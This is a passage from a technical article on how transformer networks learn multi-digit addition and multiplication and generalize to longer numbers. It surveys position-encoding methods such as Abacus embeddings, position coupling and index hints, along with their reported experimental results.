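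They combined this layout with an encoding that learns one vector for each distance between tokens. A network trained on five-digit numbers therefore learns the vector for "21 tokens back" and uses the same vector to find the matching digit in a much longer number. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* gives two conditions for such a lookup to work on longer inputs. The distance must be constant, and the encoding must be able to give its highest score to that distance.

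The width has to be fixed before training, much like the largest ID in position coupling, and every problem then has the same number of tokens. With longer numbers, digits fill places that had held only padding.

The network is also different. It has six layers and reads the whole problem in both directions, like the language model BERT. It produces all the answer digits at once, so it can't use a finished answer digit to work out the next carry.

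### From five digits to fifty

Sabbaghi and colleagues trained their networks on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to five digits. Accuracy dropped sharply at six digits with absolute positions. With relative positions, it declined gradually and stayed high on much longer numbers, then fell abruptly at 50 digits. At that length the numbers filled the whole width, which left no padding between the plus sign and the second operand. Every training problem had padding there, and the researchers conclude that the network had come to depend on it. They report large fluctuations, and they too used longer problems to help choose checkpoints.

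They also tried to teach the alignment through the training data alone. Appending the same number of zeros to both operands moves the digits into higher columns without making the sum harder. A network with absolute positions trained this way got 99.7% of these shifted sums right, so it had learned to add in every column. But it got only 81% of ordinary ten-digit sums right, and its most common errors were in the units digit, which it got right 90% of the time.

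The likely cause is a gap in the training data. The nonzero digits in a training problem never covered more than five neighbouring columns, so if the units column contained a nonzero digit, every column from the sixth upwards was empty. The network never had to ignore high digits while adding the units, and Sabbaghi and colleagues think it learned false connections between the two.

In another test, Sabbaghi and colleagues inserted up to 20 random text tokens before, between and after the two numbers in each problem, so the distance between matching digits varied from one problem to the next. To handle this, they based the position vectors on place value, so that two units digits had the same relation wherever they stood. The network generalized as well as it had without the text. This version is the closest to position coupling, and it likewise needs something outside the network to identify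 the digits and their place values.

### Carries again

Sabbaghi and colleagues also tested sums without carries, which separates alignment from carrying. The network with relative positions learned these sums easily and had no difficulty with longer numbers. So the layout and encoding had largely solved the alignment problem, and the gradual decline on ordinary sums came from the carries.

Accuracy fell considerably as cascades, the carry chains that pass through columns adding up to 9, grew longer. A network that writes all the digits at once has to look back through the whole cascade. Many carries in a row weren't a problem in themselves, because two digits that add up to 10 or more produce a carry whatever happens to their right.

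Long cascades are rare in random problems, both in training and in tests. In random 50-digit sums, 99.8% of cascades involve at most four columns. Cascades of length four occur in about 0.08% of random five-digit sums, or roughly 80 of the 100,000 training problems.

Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore trained other networks on more of the difficult cases. They trained one on problems in which every cascade length was equally common, and another on an even mixture of those problems and random sums. On 40-digit sums, the network trained on the mixture did best for most cascade lengths. Both networks did better than the original on cascades longer than five columns, the longest possible in the training data. The encoding was unchanged, so the improvement came from the choice of examples.

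### Is built-in structure necessary?

Sabbaghi and colleagues say they prove that a position encoding has to include this kind of structure for a network to generalize. The proof concerns a much simpler problem than addition. There are n positions arranged in a ring, each with a random input, and u_i is a number calculated from the input at position i. The correct output at each position is

$$y_i = \alpha u_i + \beta u_{i-1} + \beta u_{i+1}$$

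where α and β are constants. There are no digits and no carries. As in addition, the same local rule applies everywhere, and training fills only some of the positions while the rest contain zeros.

The network is a single attention layer without softmax, in which the attention depends only on position. It has unlimited training data, and it learns by gradient descent (repeated small adjustments that reduce the error) with a very slight pull of all position vectors towards zero. The paper compares three cases:

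- **Absolute positions.** A position that held only zeros in training has no effect on the error, so its vector receives no useful adjustment and shrinks to zero. At test time, the expected squared error there is α² + 2β².
- **Absolute positions with shifted examples.** Every vector now gets trained, but the network can still learn false connections between positions that were never filled at the same time. The proof covers only β = 0, with a single filled position in each training example. Training then strengthens the accidental connections instead of removing them.
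- **Relative positions.** The network learns one weight for each distance and uses it everywhere. The weights become α for distance zero, β for the two neighbours and zero for everything else, so the test error is zero.

A simulation with 51 positions, 10 of them filled in training, matched the theory. All three versions reached zero training error, but only the relative version was accurate at every position in the test.

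This explains how an absolute encoding can fit its training data perfectly and still fail elsewhere, and the second case matches the errors in the units digit of the shifted sums. But it doesn't establish that the structure must be in the position encoding, because the proof shows only that one simple model fails with two ways of training absolute positions. Hattie Zhou and colleagues' networks used ordinary learned absolute positions and still generalized to 50-digit sums once the text contained index hints.

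## What changes when position numbers restart at each number?

McLeish and colleagues introduced Abacus embeddings in May 2024, the same month position coupling appeared. Abacus embeddings also give digits of equal place value the same position ID, but they do it by counting digits and restarting the count at each new number. The first digit of a number gets the lowest ID, and each later digit gets an ID one higher. The program that assigns the IDs only has to check whether each token is a digit and whether the token before it was one too. It doesn't need the lengths of the numbers or information about which digits correspond.

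### Why the units have to come first

A digit's position, counted from the start of its number, matches its place value only if the number is written with its units digit first. The table compares 1234 + 567 written with the units digit first and last, counting positions from 1.

| ID | Units first: 4321+765 | Ordinary order: 1234+567 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 and 7 (both units) | 1 and 5 (thousands and hundreds) |
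| 2 | 3 and 6 (both tens) | 2 and 6 (hundreds and tens) |
| 3 | 2 and 5 (both hundreds) | 3 and 7 (tens and units) |
| 4 | 1 alone (thousands) | 4 alone (units) |

When 1234 and 567 are written with the units first, adding the digits that share an ID gives the correct sum, 1801. In ordinary order, the same procedure shifts 567 one column to the left and gives 1234 + 5670 = 6904.

To put this generally, let k be the column (0 for units) and β the ID at which the count starts. In a number with L digits, the digit in column k gets the ID

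$$\beta + k \ \text{ (units first)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \beta + L - 1 - k \ \text{ (ordinary order)}$$

Only the second formula contains the length L, so in ordinary order the IDs of matching digits are offset by the difference between the two numbers' lengths, here 4 − 3 = 1.

Two numbers of equal length would line up in either order, and zero-padding can make any two lengths equal. But the answer might still be misaligned if it has more digits than the operands. In 653 + 447 = 1100, written in ordinary order, each answer digit after the first would get an ID one higher than the operand digits in the same column. McLeish and colleagues avoid misalignment from both unequal operands and longer answers by writing every number with the units digit first.

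### How the method differs from position coupling

Cho and colleagues call Abacus almost identical to position coupling. The main differences they note are that Abacus reverses the operands as well as the answer and uses no padding. McLeish and colleagues also trained and tested on every combination of operand lengths, so their test includes adding a 7-digit number to a 93-digit number. Cho and colleagues tested unequal lengths too, but padded the shorter number with zeros.

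The methods also treat the plus and equals signs differently. In position coupling, the network uses the ID of the equals sign to find the units digits. Abacus gives every non-digit token the ID 0, and the ID of the units digits changes from one training batch to the next, so the network has to find them another way, for example by looking for the digit just after the plus sign. After that, the shared IDs are enough, because the first answer digit has the same ID as the units digits it came from, and the next pair is always one ID higher.

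### The random start and the highest ID

In training, the count starts at a random ID between 1 and k, where k is normally 100. Every number in a training batch uses the same start, which keeps matching digits aligned. In testing, the count always starts at 1.

McLeish and colleagues adapted this from Ruoss and colleagues' random position IDs, and it serves the same purpose as the random start in position coupling. The sum of two 20-digit numbers can have 21 digits, so the IDs in training go up to 100 + 20 = 120. Adding two 100-digit numbers requires IDs only up to 101.

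Every ID in a 100-digit problem has occurred in training, but no training problem contains more than 21 different digit IDs. The network therefore never had to ignore a digit with ID 90 while adding the pair with ID 5. Sabbaghi and colleagues' networks learned false connections between columns from a similar gap in their training data. Such connections could also cause some of the errors with Abacus, though McLeish and colleagues don't test for them.

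The network can't use position IDs beyond the trained range. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* proves that the vector for an untrained position is statistically independent of the task, so it contains no learned information about which positions to attend to.

To go beyond 100 digits, McLeish and colleagues set k to 101 and trained five networks on sums of up to 20 digits. All five correctly answered at least 95% of sums at lengths up to 120 digits, six times the training length. With this k, the highest trained ID is 101 + 20 = 121, just enough for the 121 digits in the answer to a 120-digit sum with a final carry. The sixfold figure therefore reflects where the trained IDs end, and the networks might have managed longer numbers with a larger k.

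Raising k spreads the same amount of training over more vectors, so each vector gets less. The highest IDs are also rare. With k = 100, ID 120 occurs only when the count starts at 100 and the answer has 21 digits, which happens in far fewer than one training problem in 10,000. McLeish and colleagues found that training on longer numbers improved accuracy above 100 digits, and they attribute this partly to the additional IDs that longer numbers use.

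### From 20 digits to 100

For the main experiments, McLeish and colleagues trained 16-layer decoder-only networks from scratch on 20 million sums of numbers with up to 20 digits, with every pair of lengths equally common. The networks used the usual mask that hides later tokens. Each training run took one day on a single graphics card. They tested the networks on 100 problems for each pair of lengths up to 100 digits and averaged the results of three runs.

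With Abacus embeddings and no other changes, the networks got 92.9% of sums right beyond the trained lengths. This figure averages over many pairs of lengths, so it isn't the score for adding two 100-digit numbers. It also averages over three runs, so one failed run would lower it by about 30 percentage points. That makes it a stricter measure than the best of ten runs, which Yongchao Zhou and colleagues reported for index hints.

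Networks with FIRE or no position encoding did much worse. In *Everything we know about LLMs doing Arithmetic*, Loeber reports that the earlier methods scored 20–30% on the same test. Comparing the Abacus networks to those with no position encoding best isolates the effect of Abacus, because the Abacus networks had no other position encoding. Both kinds of network wrote their answers units digit first and trained on the same sums, so easier carries can't explain the difference.

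McLeish and colleagues also tried index hints with FIRE and randomized position IDs, using their own training method and numbers of up to 20 digits. The results were similar to those of Yongchao Zhou and colleagues, whose networks had reached only 25 digits after training on numbers of up to 20. The Abacus networks therefore generalized much further from the same training length, without the extra text that hints require. One possible reason is that the program assigns an ID to each answer digit as it appears, so the network has no markers to match or write. *Position as Probability* (2025) classes Abacus as a generalized form of index hints. The IDs do serve the same function as hints, but the network receives them differently.

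### Input injection and looped layers

McLeish and colleagues then changed the network in two ways. In a standard transformer, the digits and their IDs enter only at the first layer. Input injection adds their vectors again at every layer. A looped transformer runs the same group of layers several times, feeding the output of each run into the next. During training, part of the error comes from a run with a smaller, randomly chosen number of loops.

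With both changes, accuracy on problems longer than those in training rose from 92.9% to 99.1%, an 87% reduction in errors. The longer number in a typical problem in this test has about 70 digits. If errors were independent across digits, the error rate per digit would have fallen from about 1 in 950 to 1 in 7,700.

Both Loeber and *Position as Probability* give the accuracy of Abacus as 97.9%. This figure is probably for the standard network with input injection. McLeish and colleagues report that the best looped network had half the error rate of that network, and going from 97.9% to 99.1% cuts the error rate from 2.1% to 0.9%. If the 97.9% figure does include input injection, then input injection accounts for most of the improvement.

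The best looped network with a total depth of 16 layers ran eight layers twice. It did better than a network with 16 separate layers, though it had 64 million parameters and the other had 122 million, so extra capacity can't explain the improvement. The second pass through the layers helped, because networks with a total depth of only eight layers were less accurate.

All of these networks received the same IDs, so the standard network's additional errors didn't come from missing information about place value. But they could still have been alignment errors, because the standard network has to preserve each digit's ID through many layers while it calculates the sum, and it may lose some of that information. Input injection would help by giving every layer a new copy of the IDs.

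McLeish and colleagues looped layers for a different reason. Addition repeats one rule in every column, and they expected repeated layers to help with problems that take many steps. If they are right, the improvement from looping would come from better calculation. They don't sort the addition errors by type, so it's unclear how many involved carries.

Neither change is essential for long sums, since Cho and colleagues' one-layer networks reached 200 digits without them, though with the help of zero-padding.

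According to *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), index hints, position coupling and related methods reach two to three times the training length with high but not perfect accuracy. Abacus reached a higher multiple, but its 99.1% accuracy still isn't exact. A network that had fully learned the school method and applied it reliably would make no errors within the range of its trained IDs.

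### A task with nothing to carry

McLeish and colleagues also tested a task that requires alignment but almost no calculation. The network receives two strings, a longer one of all zeros and a shorter one of zeros with a single 1. It has to write a string as long as the longer one, with the 1 in the same place as in the shorter one. For example, 001 and 00000 give 00100. This is a bitwise OR, which writes a 1 wherever either string has one. Each position is independent, so there are no carries.

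The networks trained on strings of up to 20 digits. All three designs (standard, standard with input injection, and looped) generalized to longer strings better with Abacus than with FIRE or no encoding. Because the task consists almost entirely of matching positions, this result supports the claim that shared IDs improve alignment more directly than the addition results do.

But the networks were less accurate on this task than on addition. Most of their errors were one zero too many or too few. McLeish and colleagues suspect that having to write the same token repeatedly causes these errors. In a long run of zeros, only the ID distinguishes one digit from the next. Shen and colleagues' networks without a position encoding had similar trouble with numbers such as 777777777.

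The training data may also partly explain the lower scores. There are only 3,080 different problems of this kind with strings of up to 20 digits, even if the order of the two strings counts, while the addition networks trained on 20 million sums. The team also used one hour of computing per network instead of 24. The lower scores therefore don't show that alignment is harder than addition.

The errors show that a network can have the right IDs and still fail to track its position, even when there is nothing to carry. Some of the remaining addition errors could have the same cause. Looped networks also beat standard ones on this task when both used FIRE or no encoding. Looping can therefore help on a task without carries, so its benefit in addition isn't good evidence that the errors it removed were carry errors.

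### Sorting and the limits of place value

Sorting involves no addition, but it also requires alignment, because a network has to compare digits of equal place value to decide which of two numbers is larger. McLeish and colleagues gave each number in a list a letter and had the network write the letters in order, from smallest number to largest. The numbers were written with their digits reversed, so the correct output for a:64957, b:99963, c:10218, d:7141, e:05781 is d, e, b, a, c.

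The networks had eight layers and trained on lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. The table shows how often they put the whole list in the right order.

| Longest numbers and lists in the test | FIRE | Abacus | Abacus with FIRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 digits, 10 numbers | 55.3% | 68.6% | 67.3% |
| 10 digits, 30 numbers | 21.4% | 9.7% | 21.1% |
| 20 digits, 20 numbers | 14.7% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
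| 30 digits, 30 numbers | 3.7% | 2.7% | 4.5% |

Abacus did better than FIRE on longer numbers and worse on longer lists. This makes sense because its position IDs restart at each number, so they identify the units digit of every number in the list but don't distinguish the third number from the twentieth. FIRE doesn't encode place values, but it does encode distances across the whole text. A network with both encodings kept nearly all of Abacus's advantage on longer numbers and did about as well as FIRE on longer lists.

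Abacus can be combined with FIRE or rotary encoding because it adds a vector to each digit before the first layer, while the other two act within attention. McLeish and colleagues tested both combinations on addition, using 16-layer networks with input injection trained on numbers of up to 20 digits. Adding Abacus to FIRE let the networks add much longer numbers than they could with FIRE alone. Adding it to rotary encoding also improved accuracy on longer numbers, though the team considers the combination with FIRE more promising.

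On lists that were longer in both respects, with both encodings, the looped network found the smallest number more often than the standard network (68.5% vs. 49.7%) but put the whole list in order less often (2.6% vs. 4.5%).

### Subtraction and multiplication

In another experiment, McLeish and colleagues trained looped networks on an even mix of addition and subtraction, with numbers of up to 20 digits. The networks generalized to much longer numbers on both operations. Subtraction adds a difficulty because swapping the two numbers changes the answer. Digits in the same place have the same ID, so the IDs don't show which number a digit belongs to. The network has to get that information from something else, such as the position of the minus sign.

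The looped networks for multiplication were trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, with eight times as much computing as for addition. With Abacus, they were nearly perfect within that range. FIRE networks did poorly on the hardest problems, in which both numbers were long, and adding Abacus improved their accuracy on these.

That result concerns only the lengths used in training. Cho and colleagues say these multiplication networks generalize poorly to longer numbers, probably because shared IDs don't pair the digits that multiplication needs. The product of a digit in column i and a digit in column j belongs in column i + j. To write the hundreds digit of an answer, a network has to combine hundreds with units, tens with tens, and units with hundreds, along with any carry. Longer numbers add more pairs to each column. The IDs provide the column numbers, but the network still has to add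 them, and Hattie Zhou and colleagues expect that kind of arithmetic on positions not to generalize.

Cho and colleagues got multiplication to generalize with position coupling, from 40 digits to 90 in the first number, but they kept the second number at two digits. Each answer digit then depends on only a few digits, however long the first number is. Later that year, *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) still listed multiplication among the notoriously difficult tasks for length generalization.

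### A later test on a pretrained model

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, tested a similar method by fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model pretrained on ordinary text, on sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. They compared this with a method that adds a vector calculated from each number's value and trains the model to represent features such as columns and carries.

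| Method | Up to 20 digits | 21–22 digits | 23–24 digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Number vectors and extra training signals | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Abacus-style position IDs | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The Abacus-style IDs gave the best results on the longest numbers, even though the other method trained the model directly on carries and was more accurate within the training range. This supports the view that difficulty aligning digits was a large part of why the plain model couldn't get past 20 digits.

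But the model still failed on about two-thirds of sums with only three or four extra digits, while McLeish and colleagues' networks handled 80 extra digits. Barman and colleagues point out that the IDs don't compute carries, and conclude that a model can line up digits without having a procedure that works reliably as numbers grow.

Differences from the original experiment could explain much of the gap. Barman and colleagues used 50,000 training examples, 400 times fewer than McLeish and colleagues, and their model still made errors at the lengths it had trained on. Their example problems also show numbers in ordinary order. If the Abacus-style runs used that order too, the model had to predict carries from columns it hadn't yet added. McLeish and colleagues avoided this by writing the units first.

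## Can the remedy work where place value is not marked in advance?

Index hints, position coupling and Abacus embeddings all rely on a designer who knows which digits correspond. One rule is enough for adding two whole numbers, and a short program can apply it. Multiplication needs more rules, and ordinary text containing numbers doesn't come with any such rules.

### Padding and digit order in multiplication

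Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on 300,000 multiplication problems with factors of one to five digits. The network had to write the product without intermediate steps. The table shows the four formats they compared, using 73866 × 1001 as the example.

| Format | Second factor | Product | Accuracy on two five-digit factors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 1001 | 73939866 | 1% |
| Reversed product | 1001 | 66893937 | 2% |
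| Zero-padding | 01001 | 0073939866 | 59% |
| Both | 01001 | 6689393700 | 100% |

The test problems were no longer than the training problems, so the experiment doesn't test length generalization. But memorization can't explain the perfect score, because the training data contained only about 12,000 of the 8.1 billion possible products of two five-digit numbers.

Padding gives every problem the same layout, so a digit's position in the text gives its place value. The units digit of the second factor, for example, is always the eleventh token. Without padding, the network first has to find the multiplication sign, and there are 25 combinations of factor lengths, each with its own layout.

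The scores for reversed products without padding suggest that the network learned these layouts more or less separately. It got 97% of problems right when one factor had three digits and the other four, but only 28% when both had four. The training data contained about 12,000 problems of each kind, which covers 0.15% of the possible three-by-four-digit problems but only 0.015% of the four-by-four-digit ones. With padding added, accuracy was 100% on both, perhaps because all 300,000 examples then taught the network the same layout.

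Padding alone isn't enough because the network still has to output the hardest digit first. The first digit of a product can depend on every digit of both factors, and the carries are much larger than in addition, reaching 44 in 99999 × 99999.

Reversing the product makes carries easier, though not as easy as in addition, where the network can work out the carry from the digit it has just written. In the middle column of 99999 × 99999, the five digit products add up to 405 and the answer digit is 0, so the incoming carry must end in 5. It could be 5, 15, 25 or 35, and the network has to look at other columns to find out which.

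Changing the training problems can partly replace padding. Shen and colleagues shortened the second factor to its last digit in a third of the training problems. Without padding, accuracy on reversed products then rose from 28% to 84% for four-digit factors and from 2% to 17% for five-digit factors.

With padding and reversal, networks trained on factors of up to 15 digits multiplied almost perfectly up to 12 digits and got 84% of the 15-digit products right. But the designer has to choose the padded width before training, and a longer number doesn't fit.

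### Position coupling for multiplication

Position coupling doesn't need a fixed width, but multiplication doesn't pair digits as neatly as addition does. When a long number is multiplied by a two-digit number, column k of the product depends on digit k of the long number times the units digit of the short one, plus digit k − 1 times the tens digit, plus a carry. If digits of equal place value share an ID, the network can use the answer digit's ID to find the right part of the long number. It has to find the short number's two digits separately, because they keep the IDs for units and tens whichever column is being computed.

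Cho and colleagues found that this takes more than one layer. With one layer, networks couldn't even learn the training problems, but with two or more they generalized to longer first factors. The same paper constructs a two-layer network with ten attention heads that multiplies correctly when the long factor has up to

$$2^{\lfloor (d-34)/6 \rfloor} - 3$$

digits, where d is the length of the vector for each token. For 1,021 digits, d has to be 94. The one-layer construction for addition handles 1,022 digits with d = 37.

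### Running totals and more sets of IDs

Adding many numbers at once is also hard, because each answer digit depends on a digit from every operand. Cho and colleagues examined a network that added eleven numbers without writing out intermediate steps and found that it attended to eleven positions at once.

In this follow-up, from October 2024, they had networks write out a running total after each number, units first. Every token also got two IDs, one for its column and one for the number it belongs to. For 57 + 48 + 96 = 201, the IDs are as follows:

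| Part of the problem | Tokens | Column IDs | Number ID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First operand | 0 5 7 + | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1 |
| Second operand | 0 4 8 + | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2 |
| Third operand | 0 9 6 | 4, 3, 2 | 3 |
| Starting total | = 0 0 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| Total after 57 | > 7 5 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 |
| Total after 48 | > 5 0 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| Total after 96 | > 1 0 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |

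To write the total 105 (501 when reversed), the network adds the operand 48 and the running total 57, which both have number ID 2. The column IDs show which of their digits to pair. Each step therefore adds only two numbers, however many operands there are.

The networks trained on adding two to ten numbers of up to ten digits each. Those given running totals but no coupling could barely add 13 numbers of 12 digits. Networks with coupling scored close to zero on anything larger than the training problems when they had no running totals.

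The combination worked much better. Networks with two layers and two heads per layer had a median exact match of at least 90% at every problem size up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. The largest problems require 1,023 correct tokens, so if errors were independent, a 90% exact match would require about 99.99% accuracy on each token. The larger standard network, with six layers, fell to 67.8% at its worst problem size.

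Multiplication needed a third set of IDs. For 37 × 925, the network first multiplies 37 by each digit of 925, which gives 185, 74 and 333, and then writes the running totals 185, 925 and 34225. The 4 in 74 is in the units column, but it counts as tens in the total because the 2 in 925 stands for twenty. The third set of IDs includes this shift, whereas with Abacus embeddings the network would have to add column numbers to find it.

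With written working, networks trained on factors of up to ten digits had a median exact-match accuracy of at least 78.55% on all multiplication sizes up to 20 digits by 15 digits. Without it, they failed even at the trained lengths unless one factor was short.

The approach also works outside arithmetic when the structure is known. In the original position coupling paper, Cho and colleagues trained a network to fill in how many mines surround each empty cell of a Minesweeper board, giving each cell a row ID and a column ID. After training on boards 5 to 9 cells wide, the network was more than 98% accurate on boards 12 cells wide.

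But each extension requires more from the designer. Addition needed one set of IDs, many operands needed two, and multiplication needed three, plus a format for the intermediate steps. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they rely heavily on intuition for these choices, and that their method applies only to tasks with a well-defined structure.

### Can a network predict the IDs?

Position coupling also requires the program to determine the ID of every answer token before the network generates that token. For addition problems, the IDs depend only on the length of the numbers, but in other tasks they depend on the content.

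Golowich and colleagues use variable assignment as an example. The network gets a list of assignments between variables and must follow the chain from one variable for a set number of steps. Each step determines which assignment matters next, so a program that supplied the next ID would be doing part of the task.

The proposed solution, Predictive Position Coupling, adds a second output to the network so that it predicts both the next token and that token's position ID at each step. Both predictions become input for the following step. An answer counts as correct only if every token and every ID is right.

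This method removes the need to supply IDs while the network writes, but people still have to design the ID scheme. The training data contain the correct IDs, so the network learns to apply a known scheme rather than discover one. The method would change little for two-number addition, because the next ID is always one lower than the last and the digits in the question would still need IDs supplied from outside.

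Golowich and colleagues based the method on their sparsity theory, which requires each prediction to depend on only a few tokens with nearby IDs. If L is the longest training length and M the test length, their theorem limits the error at length M to

$$\eta_L\,\eta_M\,L\,M^2\,\delta$$

Here δ is the error of the best rule the model could learn. The η terms measure how much the likely positions of the relevant tokens vary with length. In a simple case, η equals the length, and the limit becomes L²M³δ. For L = 50 and M = 500, that is about 3 × 10¹¹ times δ, so the theorem's guarantee is useful only if the model could learn a nearly perfect rule.

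In one experiment, networks trained on texts of 20 to 50 tokens had to decide whether the number of 1s among a few marked bits was odd or even. Those trained with up to eight marked bits were nearly perfect at 500 tokens, but accuracy fell quickly when there were more marked bits than in training, even at the trained lengths. Adding marked bits thus hurt accuracy more than lengthening the text did.

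In another experiment, networks with Predictive Position Coupling computed the parity of a whole string, writing intermediate results as they went. Some wrote a result after every bit, and others after every second, third or fourth bit. Writing less often means fewer chances for a mistake, but each result depends on more tokens. The networks that wrote after every bit generalized best.

On variable assignment with chains of two to five steps, the method generalized well to three times the training length. Accuracy fell considerably when either the coupled IDs or the working was removed. Golowich and colleagues did not test the method on addition.

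They also looked for the same kind of sparsity in ordinary text. They trained a language model on passages of 64 tokens and extended it to 128. For each prediction, they picked the five tokens from outside the most recent 64 that helped most. Restoring only those five improved predictions about as much as restoring all the earlier tokens. However, they chose the five using the correct next token, which a model doesn't have when it generates text.

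### Learning positions without supplied IDs

A more ambitious approach has the network compute the positions itself. *Position as Probability* proposes PRISM, a method that trains only on the text of the problems. At each token, a small recurrent network controls a counter. The network can reset the counter to zero, and it can add one, subtract one or leave the count unchanged. If it learned to reset at every plus and equals sign and to add one at every digit, the counter would restart at each number, as Abacus IDs do.

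Training by gradient descent doesn't work well with hard choices, so PRISM keeps a probability for every possible position. Let h(i) be the probability that the counter is at i. If there is no reset, the update is

$$h_{\text{new}}(i) = p_{\text{stay}}\,h(i) + p_{\text{up}}\,h(i-1) + p_{\text{down}}\,h(i+1)$$

The network then blends the position vectors in proportion to these probabilities.

Small uncertainties about position accumulate over a long number. If the counter had a 90% probability of moving up at each digit and otherwise stayed put, only 4% of the probability would be on the right position after 30 digits. PRISM therefore sharpens the distribution after every step by raising each probability to a power greater than one and rescaling.

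*Position as Probability* reports that networks trained on ten-digit addition and multiplication generalized to more than 30 digits, with the working written out. Each step of the working for addition takes five tokens, so the network has to learn to move its counter one digit further along the operands every five tokens. The result is direct evidence that a network can learn a form of alignment without labelled digits. Cho and colleagues' position-coupled networks generalized from ten digits to 70 without written working, so the designed IDs took addition further in these two experiments.

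### Sums inside sentences

In all these experiments, the input was only a problem in a fixed format. Shen and colleagues also tested addition within dialogue, where a student asks for a sum and a teacher answers. The dialogues contained many sums of two-digit and three-digit numbers but few of longer numbers. The researchers added plain sums, many with four-digit and five-digit numbers, to see whether the network could use what it learned from them in conversation.

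The first two result columns in the table come from the same networks, tested on five-digit sums. For the last column, the plain sums in the training data had random spaces between characters.

| Position information | Sum on its own | Sum in dialogue | In dialogue, after training with random spaces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary absolute positions | 98% | 12% | 82% |
| None | 1% | 99% | 99% |
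| Random tag on each token | 100% | 86% | 91% |

With absolute positions, the network could add five-digit numbers in plain sums but almost never in a conversation. It did no better there than a network trained on dialogues alone, which scored 13%. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the fixed layout of the plain sums, which lets the network rely on positions that don't carry over to dialogue.

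Removing the encoding fixed the dialogue problem, but accuracy on plain sums, which was 22% halfway through training, later fell to 1%. Shen and colleagues describe this as a stability problem, because the network has to find another way to track position. Random tags worked well in both settings.

Yudin (2026), in *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic*, isolated the effect of position more directly. A small transformer with learned absolute positions added two numbers below 97 and gave the remainder after division by 97. It chose one of 97 possible answers, so it didn't have to write digits or track its place in an answer. It got 99.0% of problems right when they began at the first character, but only 0.7%, no better than guessing, when filler text pushed the same kind of problem eight characters to the right.

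Yudin then trained networks on problems that started anywhere from character 10 to character 70. Accuracy at positions 16 to 64 rose to 97% or more, but it was now 5.7% at position 0 and 8.0% at position 8. The training had only extended the range of positions where the networks were accurate.

Unfamiliar wording caused similar failures. The original network got 1.2% of problems right when they appeared in new sentences. Training on varied positions raised this to 60.3%, and a fuller method that also varied the wording raised it to 80.5%. Networks trained with the fuller method had also seen markers at the start and end of each expression during training, and they got 94.5% right when the test included these markers. The markers show where the numbers are, which is again information from outside, although they don't give place values.

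To use Abacus IDs on text, a program would have to reverse every number, because text usually puts the largest place value first. The IDs do seem well suited to text in one way, since they don't change when a sentence moves.

Decimals would still cause trouble. McLeish and colleagues' rule restarts the count after any non-digit character, including a decimal point. Reversed, 12.5 and 3.25 become 5.21 and 52.3, so the 5 that stands for five tenths gets the same ID as the 5 that stands for five hundredths. A designer could write separate rules for decimals, dates and times.

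### One token per number

Another option is to encode each number as a single token, so there are no separate digits to line up. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of doing this.

The simplest method, xVal, multiplies one learned vector by the number's value. Values have to stay between −5 and 5, which leaves too little precision for long numbers.

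FoNE represents a number by a set of angles, like the hands of a clock. One hand goes round once every 10 units, the next once every 100, the next once every 1,000. For each hand k, the vector contains

$$\cos\frac{2\pi x}{10^k} \quad\text{and}\quad \sin\frac{2\pi x}{10^k}$$

To add two numbers, the network only has to add the angles for each hand. This is the calculation for 653 + 49, with angles in fractions of a full turn:

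| Units per turn | 653 | 49 | Sum, without full turns | Final digits of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 02 |
| 1,000 | 0.653 | 0.049 | 0.702 | 702 |

The network doesn't have to work out any carries. The second hand's angle already includes the units digit, so the carry from 3 + 9 is part of the sum.

Multiplication has no such shortcut. Kreitner and colleagues prove that each angle of the product depends on many angles of both factors, and that the calculation amounts to ordinary long multiplication. The problem of pairing digits therefore recurs within the vector.

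Kreitner and colleagues instead propose BitTokens, which store a number in the binary floating-point format that computers use, with separate bits for the sign, exponent and significant digits. They report that even small language models learn basic arithmetic almost perfectly with this encoding.

Some alignment is still needed here too. In floating-point format, 8 is 1.0 × 2³ and 1 is 1.0 × 2⁰, so their leading bits occupy the same place in the vector although they have different place values. To add them, the network has to shift one by three places. The format's fixed width limits the number of useful shifts, so training can cover them. It also limits precision. Kreitner and colleagues worked with numbers of up to 15 significant digits, and an exact hundred-digit sum would need a different format.

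Existing language models have something like FoNE's angles. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found wave patterns in the vectors for number tokens in several open models, precise enough to recover the numbers almost perfectly. OLMo 2 32B was an exception. Less precise vectors were associated with some of the models' arithmetic errors, and correcting the vectors improved accuracy. This structure covers only the digits within one token, so a model still has to line up the tokens of a longer number.

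### Do large pretrained models use these encodings?

No published paper appears to describe a large pretrained model that uses Abacus-like encodings. Companies often keep model details private, so one may exist.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* gives a practical reason why they might be rare. It argues that methods such as Abacus have to be part of a model's training from the start and often can't be added later. Barman and colleagues added Abacus-style IDs to a pretrained model by fine-tuning it, but the model was small and gained only a few digits.

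According to the same survey, some developers have changed how numbers are split into tokens instead. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, uses a fixed rule to split numbers into tokens of up to three digits, whereas the usual method splits them according to how often each piece occurs in text. For existing models, the survey recommends fine-tuning on varied numerical examples and letting the model write out its working.

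## Does repairing alignment show that the model had the right algorithm?

The success of index hints, position coupling and Abacus embeddings makes it tempting to conclude that the networks that fail without them could already add and just couldn't find the digits. But there are three ways to read the success of a remedy:

- The failing network had a general column rule, and only alignment was missing.
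- The remedy does part of the addition. Lining up the columns is a step of the school method, and the designer now supplies that step.
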